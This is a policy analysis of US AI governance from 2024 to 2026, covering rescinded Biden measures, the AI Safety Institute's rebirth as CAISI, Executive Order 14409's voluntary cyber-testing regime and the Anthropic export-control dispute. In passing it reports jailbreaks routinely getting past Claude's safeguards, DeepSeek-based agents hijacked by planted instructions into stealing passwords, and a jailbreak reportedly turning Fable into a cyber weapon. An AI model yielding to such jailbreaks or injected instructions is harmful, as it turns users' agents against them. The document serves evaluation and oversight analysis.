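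The security group's advantage depends on how individual measures are classified. If the 2024 memorandum counts as lost because Trump rescinded it, the security group falls to three of eight, or 38 percent, slightly behind the other group. The data-centre order could also be counted as a security measure. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* describes its subject as infrastructure for economic competitiveness, but Sullivan had argued that the country would risk falling behind unless it built data centres and power plants quickly. Moving the order gives security a large lead, with five of nine against one of four. The cases are also not independent, because a single signature ended the reporting duty, the civil rights provisions and the worker provisions. Thirteen cases like these don't support a meaningful survival rate, and the individual histories are more informative.

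### Why a defence statute did not save the reporting duty

The reporting duty rested on a defence statute and still ended on the first day of the second Trump administration, which makes it the most important counterexample to the idea that a national security basis protects a measure.

The Commerce Department had used the reporting duty once, in a compulsory survey of AI developers on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed, in a Federal Register notice (2024), that companies report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. It argued that military suppliers needed access to the best models, that the models had to be reliable enough for dangerous work, that hostile actors might disable or manipulate them, and that adversaries or terrorists might use them to develop weapons.

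The last of these would require companies to hand over test results on biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. The department said the results would help it decide whether to invest in the defence industry. That is an odd main reason to ask about self-replication, and the wording makes more sense as an attempt to fit a safety concern into a law about industrial supply.

Advocates had hoped the security label would strengthen safety rules, but it did not strengthen this duty. A defender of the framing could argue that the duty was never a true security measure, so its repeal is weak evidence about how well such measures last. That argument still concedes most of what advocates had hoped the label would achieve.

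The reporting duty could be ended despite the statute, which allows the president to collect information "in his discretion" but does not require him to. If Congress had required the reports by law, Trump would have needed Congress to end them.

The repeal alone does not show that anyone weighed the duty on its merits, because the duty was one section of an order that Republicans had promised to repeal in full. Trump could have reissued the duty separately the next day under the same statute. He returned to the subject in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the new order's tasks resembled those in Biden's order. But the new order made participation voluntary for developers.

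The cloud rule had even stronger roots in national security policy. It would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule carried out parts of Biden's AI order and an older order on cyberattacks. Trump signed the older order, the White House's *Executive Order 13984* (2021), on the last full day of his first term. In March 2025 he told Congress that the national emergency over cyberattacks, on which that order relied, remained in effect.

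So the new administration had a legal basis for the rule and a security argument from its own side. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that same month. Biden's officials are partly to blame, because they published the proposal in January 2024 and did not finish it in their remaining year.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

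The National Security Memorandum on AI lasted much longer than Biden's AI order. The national security adviser's review was due by 6 March 2025, but Trump did not rescind the memorandum until 5 June 2026. Its status as a national security document seems to have helped, because security staff were assigned to review it instead of it being put on the list of 78. All of Biden's national security memoranda received the same treatment, however, so the reason was the type of document and not any argument about AI.

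Formal survival is also weak evidence of what agencies did. The full text, in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), sets deadlines from 30 to 540 days. Biden left office 88 days after signing it, so only the 30-day and 45-day deadlines fell in his term. Testing at least two frontier models before release, for example, was due in April 2025, under the Trump administration.

The Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and "associated guidance". Its four goals are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial models to government work, ensure that the models are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for how they use them.

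| Subject | Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Trump's memorandum, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI | A working group to simplify purchasing | New purchasing procedures within 120 days, with several suppliers | Kept and strengthened |
| Computing power | Plan government facilities with large AI models in mind | A plan for secure facilities within 90 days | Kept |
| Foreign spying on AI companies | Review intelligence priorities and find weak points in supply chains | Share threat intelligence with willing companies and help vet their staff | Kept and extended |
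| Research | Safety, trustworthiness, security and reliability | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Kept in part |
| Civilian testing before release | The Commerce Department's institute leads | No mention | Dropped here, continues elsewhere |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical tests of models | Several agencies build classified tests | No mention in the public text | Dropped, unless the classified annex covers them |
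| Rights safeguards | Banned uses, minimum precautions and yearly inventories | Obey existing law, with a new policy due within 90 days | Replaced |
| Foreign AI experts | Make it easier for them to enter and work | No mention | Dropped |
| International rules | A strategy for shared norms on safe AI | A strategy for sharing intelligence on foreign AI with allies | Replaced |

These results are more informative than the comparison between the thirteen measures, because every item in the 2024 memorandum had a security justification and the same president decided on all of them. The security justification therefore cannot explain why some items survived and others did not. Agreement with the new administration's existing aims explains more. For example, Biden's memorandum called the entry of skilled foreigners "a national security priority", but Trump had campaigned on restricting immigration,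 and the item did not survive.

Critics reacted most strongly to the loss of the rights safeguards. Biden's officials had detailed these in a companion framework, which Trump's order to rescind associated guidance covers on any natural reading. The framework had banned agencies from using AI to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, according to CSIS. It had also let agencies' chief AI officers waive its precautions for urgent work. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights.

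EPIC's criticism has merit, because a general instruction to obey the law is weaker than a list of banned uses. The new memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech. The policy it ordered for security agencies is also supposed to follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, so some of the precautions could return, though they would again depend on what the president wants.

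Observers disagreed about the overall direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interpreted the memorandum and Executive Order 14409 together as signs that the administration was becoming more careful after giving companies a relatively free hand. Both readings have support, since security agencies must now adopt AI faster and with fewer specific limits, while the government has taken more interest in what companies' most dangerous models can do.

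The vocabulary changed along with the policy. Biden's memorandum defined AI safety as limiting harm from misuse, accidents and "unintended behavior". The word "safety" does not appear in the public text of Trump's memorandum. But that text defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape its behaviour towards chosen objectives. An advocate worried about loss of control could welcome both definitions.

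The memorandum is at least as much about control over suppliers. It requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warns contractors that agencies must end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A developer that shut down a model it had come to think unsafe could therefore breach the policy.

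### Other explanations for what lasted

A president can revoke an executive order in a day, while a regulation usually takes longer to remove. The Diffusion Rule, for example, stayed on the books for 18 months after officials stopped enforcing it. Ease of repeal does not explain Trump's choices on his first day, however, because he revoked the AI order but kept the data-centre order, the cybersecurity order and the 2024 memorandum, which he could have revoked just as easily. In June 2025 he amended the cybersecurity order, including its provisions on AI, digital identity and secure software, according to Crowell's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025). The Congressional Research Service (2025) observed that he had still not revoked any earlier order on cybersecurity.

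This contrast is the best evidence that a security purpose gave a document some protection. Two of the three documents Trump spared were security documents, and the one he revoked mixed security with civil rights and labour policy. But he may have revoked the AI order simply because it was the only one of the four that his party had publicly promised to repeal.

Whether a measure burdened companies tracks its survival more closely than whether it concerned security. Five of the thirteen measures placed duties or limits on private companies: the reporting duty, the rule for quarterly reports, the cloud rule, the Diffusion Rule and the chip controls. Only the chip controls survived, while five of the other eight measures survived in some form. These counts come from the same hand-sorted cases and deserve the same suspicion, but officials' statements support the pattern. In his January order,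 Trump complained of "barriers to American AI innovation", and the Commerce Department said the Diffusion Rule would burden American companies. This does not show that companies lobbied against each measure, since an administration that dislikes regulation may lift such burdens without being asked.

The chip controls are an important exception because they survived despite costing Nvidia billions of dollars in sales. They were aimed at China and had strong support from both parties in Congress, which the reporting duty lacked. A security argument may protect an expensive measure when the argument is about a foreign rival and Congress is paying attention.

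Hostility to their content explains the end of the civil rights and worker provisions better than company costs do, since the provisions mostly told agencies to write guidance. The White House showed the same hostility in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), where it complained that Biden's data-centre order would have imposed pages of diversity and climate requirements on construction. Trump's new order dropped those requirements but kept the support that companies wanted, offering loans, grants and tax incentives for projects such as data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of additional power.

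Some measures survived because officials renamed or reissued them. The budget office's new memorandum on federal AI use, M-25-21, kept chief AI officers and minimum safeguards for high-impact uses such as decisions about benefits. It applies to ordinary civilian work, so national security cannot explain why those safeguards lasted. Agencies needed some rules for using AI, and revising the old ones was less work than starting again. The Commerce Department's testing institute may have survived partly for the same reason, since it already had staff and agreements with developers. But officials also took "safety" out of its name and gave it a national security task, so of the surviving measures, it is the one for which the framing most plausibly mattered.

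## Civilian testing of AI models by the US government

When President Trump returned to office, the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had a small budget and no law of its own to protect it. It survived, and by May 2026 it had agreements to test models from five leading American developers. Its security work may be one reason it survived, although it did not begin as a security project.

### Founding and first agreements

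The US Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. According to the department's announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", mainly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content.

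Congress provided $10 million for the institute's first year, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Open Philanthropy had spent slightly more per year to launch CSET.

In August 2024, the institute signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to work with UK AISI, its British counterpart, to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* points out that the memorandums were not legally binding.

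Security became much more prominent that November, when the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to help carry out Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, issued a month earlier. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The departments' participants included the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories. The institute chaired the group, which was to develop tests and run joint exercises on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others.

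The taskforce gave a civilian standards agency access to weapons experts. It also gave larger, more powerful departments a reason to want the institute to continue. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

### How an evaluation works

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their procedure in a technical report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together with what NIST has said about later agreements, it gives the following steps:

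1. The developer gives the testers access to the model for a limited time before release, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards.
2. Staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks and read the results. If it fails because of a confusing instruction or a software fault, they fix the problem.
3. Staff run the full set of tests and compare the model with similar ones that are already public.
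4. They review the results and share their findings with the developer.
5. The developer decides what to change, if anything.

Testers want weaker safeguards on the models they test because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Switching off the refusals shows what the model could do for someone who got around them. Testers can separately check how hard the refusals are to get around by trying "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse.

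In cyber tests, the model usually works as an agent. The testers' software sends it a task and a list of tools. The model proposes a command, and the software runs it on an isolated computer and returns the output. This repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. A typical task is a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text.

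US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that the American testers gave OpenAI's o1 model ten attempts at each of 40 such challenges, with up to 100 messages per attempt. They counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. This makes sense because a hacker can also try again, but it produces much higher scores than a single attempt would. A model with a 0.1 chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Experts from the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency also read transcripts of the attempts to judge how realistic the challenges were.

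The institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and in some tests it gave the model software for analysing DNA and proteins. The taskforce's remit includes chemical weapons, but neither of the two 2024 reports includes a chemistry test. The later agreements allow testing in classified settings, so the public may never see results on the most dangerous subjects.

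A low score is only weak evidence that a model is harmless. The testers had little time and spent far less on each task than hiring a person would cost. They expected users to discover better techniques after release.

The institute cannot block a model's release. Its agreements are voluntary, and both 2024 reports caution against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit to release. NIST said in May 2026, when it announced new agreements, that they supported "voluntary product improvements", but it gave no examples.

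### Two American models

The Claude test covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the public received them four weeks later. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 32.5 percent of the 40 American cyber challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. On tasks that involved improving other AI models, it achieved 57 percent of the best human improvement, compared with 48 percent for the best comparison model.

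In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks got past the version of the model's safeguards that the American testers tried, and UK AISI could also routinely get around the safeguards. The two institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Still, a government body had published an unflattering finding about a leading American product.

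The o1 report, published in December 2024, had no section on safeguards. Under Pass@10, o1 solved 45 percent of the same 40 challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. UK AISI found no such lead on its own set of 47 challenges, where o1 and the best comparison model both solved 46 percent of those at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level.

These differences are uncertain because there were only 40 challenges. The standard error of a 35 percent score is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 40), or about 7.5 percentage points. Claude's deficit of 2.5 points amounts to one challenge and is almost no evidence that it was worse at this kind of hacking, while o1's lead of 10 points is moderate evidence that it was better.

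### Threatened cuts and a new name

On 19 February 2025, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, according to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal jobs. Most of the AI Safety Institute's staff were that new, so Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the cuts might be fatal to the institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

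NIST dismissed far fewer people at first. Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback* reported on 10 March 2025 that the agency had fired 73 probationary staff the week before.

In late May, officials planned to rename the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

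Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a Commerce Department statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." He then gave CAISI mostly national security work. It would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, compare American models with those of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

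In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), saw the same core mission under a new name. Carson had lobbied for the institute and had reason to present its survival as a success. But the renamed institute's remit supports his view that testing would continue, as well as Carvao's view that its purpose had changed.

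### From American models to Chinese ones

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. Some hijacked agents sent scam emails or stole passwords in a simulation.

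Those are useful safety tests, but CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives and how many people downloaded the models. Lutnick presented the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that American AI dominated.

In December, CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model was only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. In Chinese, it agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with only 7 percent in English.

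On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI based this estimate on a method from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and uses the same results to estimate both the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
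| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |
| Moving software to another programming language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

Each 200 points on the ability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance. The gap was much smaller on science questions than on hacking, so a single figure of eight months omits large differences between subjects.

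The report was not propaganda, since CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

These reports show a change in what CAISI told the public. The 2024 reports examined American models before release, when the developer could still fix a problem. The later ones compared Chinese models with American ones after release, mainly to inform officials and possible users. The Trump administration told CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, which explains much of this change.

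CAISI's private work changed less. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the new administration's instructions. xAI was not among the companies that signed up to help the institute in early 2024, so its agreement suggests that the body had gained acceptance.

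CAISI therefore kept testing American models when it began comparing rivals. But outsiders can't check how demanding the private tests were or whether any developer delayed a model because of them.

### Why the institute survived

Lutnick supported NIST before anyone reported the planned cuts. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he called it "an essential hub of knowledge" and said he wanted the world to adopt American AI standards, as it had in cybersecurity. This is modest evidence, since nominees tend to praise the agencies they hope to run, but it suggests he had a reason other than weapons or espionage to keep the institute. Five AI policy groups, including ARI and the Future of Life Institute, backed his nomination partly because he supported NIST's standards work, according to Axios' *Commerce pick Lutnick gets tech nonprofit backing* (2025).

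The institute also had unusually broad support from industry. In October 2024, ITI and ARI (2024) led more than 60 organisations in asking Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. They cited national security, but also innovation and the risk that other countries would write the rules. Companies had an obvious interest in a body that offered them expert testing and a single contact in government but had no power to stop a product.

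Advocates turned to security arguments in response to the threatened cuts. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Carson called cutting NIST "a gift to China". On 10 March, eight industry and advocacy groups wrote to Lutnick accepting "the need to shift priorities toward a security-focused approach". The letter, *Advancing American AI Leadership* (i2Coalition, 2025), defends NIST's AI work without naming the AI Safety Institute.

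That letter came too late to limit the first dismissals, which NIST had made the week before. In the week of the dismissals, ARI had sent a separate letter supporting the institute by name to Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, and it may have arrived in time. The courts are another possible explanation. A federal judge had told the government's personnel office to withdraw its instruction to agencies to fire probationary staff, and the National Science Foundation had already taken back about half of those it dismissed.

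Support in Congress crossed party lines. The Republican senators Roger Wicker and Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored a bill to make the institute permanent (Senate Commerce Committee, *Tech leaders, AI innovators underscore importance of AI Safety Institute*). A Republican and a Democrat led a similar bill in the House. Neither became law before that Congress ended, so the administration could have closed the institute without anyone's approval, but support from its own party made closure more awkward. In June 2026, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, Republican Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter asking the White House to let it continue. He particularly praised its public comparisons with Chinese models.

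The best evidence that security mattered is the institute's list of tasks. Tests for cyber and weapons risks remained after the institute was renamed, but the 2025 remit does not include authenticating AI-generated content, one of its founding tasks. The institute's general popularity cannot explain the difference, because both tasks belonged to it. Lutnick's dislike of anything resembling censorship might explain it, though, since authenticating content overlaps with fighting misinformation.

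The institute would probably have survived in some form without the security framing. Lutnick wanted American standards, companies wanted a government tester they found acceptable, and officials had drafted a name that kept the word "safety" only days before they dropped the word. The framing probably improved the institute's chances of survival somewhat, and it had a larger effect on which work continued. It gave Republicans a reason to value tests that Biden's officials had started, but many of them found competition with China the most convincing reason.

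## Security agencies and the control of model testing in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it kept from the public for fear of misuse. The company claimed the model could find serious flaws in all the leading operating systems and browsers. One flaw had gone unnoticed for almost 30 years, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable AI*. By June, security officials were taking over work from CAISI, the Commerce Department's civilian testing body.

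### Mythos Preview and the dropped draft

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker break in. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help defenders repair them, but it can also help attackers exploit them first. Anthropic gave only a few organisations access to Mythos Preview, through its Project Glasswing programme. A private company was therefore choosing who got a head start, which was awkward for a government that had promised to leave AI companies alone.

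Models like Mythos threw that hands-off strategy into disarray, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted model testing to put more weight on security. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, whichever agency ran it.

Kahn reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against a draft order on AI and cybersecurity before Trump dropped it on 21 May. Trump signed a milder order 12 days later.

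### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Its first tasks concern cyber defence. Agencies had 30 days to start strengthening their own computer systems, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where government and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency had to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

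The order then sets up a process for testing models, which officials had 60 days to design:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building passes the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials. A model that passes becomes a "covered frontier model".
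4. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

For example, a developer that planned to give a covered model to a group of banks on 1 October could let the agencies examine it from 1 September. The 30 days end when the banks get the model. The order sets no waiting period before public release.

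Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order says that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies can still use their existing legal powers, which another clause leaves intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two models.

The order gave civilian testers a minor part. The designers had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but the text does not mention CAISI. The Congressional Research Service saw three ways a dangerous model could be missed: its developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The threshold also concerns only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with growing a virus.

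### Advocacy or a demonstrated capability?

Mythos explains the timing of the order much better than advocacy does. Safety advocates and AI companies had warned this administration about AI-enabled hacking since early 2025. Those warnings may have helped CAISI keep its testing work, but they did not bring in the Treasury Secretary and the NSA. Both became involved within two months of Anthropic's announcement. The order also leaves out biological weapons. Advocates had put at least as much effort into warning about those, so an order they had inspired would probably have covered them.

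Advocates can more plausibly take credit for the order's design. Voluntary testing before release had existed since the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the order's trusted-partner arrangement resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Officials who wanted to act quickly could copy arrangements that already worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such an order by mid-2026 was 0.8 with both Mythos and the earlier advocacy, 0.7 with Mythos alone and 0.1 with the advocacy alone. Mythos then raised the chance by 0.7 and the advocacy by 0.1. The true numbers are unknown, but they would have to be very different for the advocacy to have raised the chance more than Mythos did.

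Anthropic developed the model and had long argued for government testing on security grounds, so its announcement both demonstrated a capability and made a case for policy. If Anthropic had described the same model more quietly, officials might have reacted more slowly. But other developers would probably have built similar models before long, so silence would mostly have delayed the alarm.

### CAISI stops publishing

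CAISI's troubles began before the order. In April, the White House asked CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. In May, the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, but CAISI kept testing models internally. Hindustan Times reports that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. Trump signed the presidential memorandum on AI in national security three days after the order, and its section on AI threats also left out CAISI.

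OpenAI defended CAISI and asked that it get more money and responsibility. The company praised CAISI's testing as sophisticated, but it also had a commercial reason for its position, since security officials might judge a model risky and delay its release.

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finished the testing framework by its August deadline, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests were voluntary and measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks.

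The secrecy makes mistakes hard to find. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the agency set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could go unexamined and no outside expert would be able to notice. The federation also found no public criteria for trusted partners, so a bank the government turned down could not tell why.

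The federation proposed that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres work for the government under long-term contracts, have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for partners, and security agencies would keep the final decision. Adding an assessor would take time, which matters when the government has at most 30 days, but the proposal shows that outsiders can check a classified test.

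The halt to CAISI's reports was supposed to last only while agencies carried out the order, but it continued after the framework was finished. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) found that the body, by then called CAISSI, was still not publishing its research. The director who took over after April had resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

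CAISSI's budget was $10 million a year, the same sum Congress had provided for its first year and about one-eighth of what UK AISI receives. Two former officials told the news agency that the administration had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISSI more prominence and money. It is unclear how much control the arrangement gives the White House, because the officials spoke anonymously and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

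### Three legal actions against Anthropic

In 2026 the government also used security powers directly against one developer, Anthropic. It took three legal actions, two of which came from the same dispute with the Pentagon.

| Action | Date | Legal basis | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and defence contracts | 3 March | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Upheld on 25 September, rehearing request pending |
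| Second "supply chain risk" designation | March | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Set aside on 27 August |
| Licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Lifted on 30 June |

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable, the version for general use, had more safeguards and passed risky requests on cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department informed Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

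*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' differing accounts of the danger. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when it refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies.

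The suspension closed a serious gap if Sacks was right, but it did little for security if Anthropic was right, because attackers could switch to another model while defenders lost a useful one. A published test by CAISI might have shown which account was closer to the truth. CAISI's predecessor had tested the safeguards of an earlier Claude model in 2024 and published the results, but officials had stopped the reports only days before this dispute.

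The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. The first is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a rule that lets the department tell a single company, without public comment, that it needs a licence because an export might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

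It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Toronto who sends a question to Anthropic's computers receives an answer but not the model weights. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department told companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

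The department could reply that rivals can copy a model through "distillation", by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak. The rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the country as an export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from such a program to its source code.

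Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and found the authority plausible on its face. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's detailed instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But that reasoning supports a control on certain answers. It would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

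The government changed course before any court could settle the matter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, the department issued a letter allowing Mythos 5 to return for a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter left the limits on Fable unchanged (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

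In return, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so they could look for weaknesses. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong reason to settle. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, it was unclear how far competitive pressure had influenced the government's decision.

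The government used something close to a power that some safety advocates wanted it to have, but without the protections they had asked for. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a frontier model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government blocked a model without publishing a standard or an outside assessment.

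### The Pentagon's dispute over usage limits

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier AI company to put models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain.

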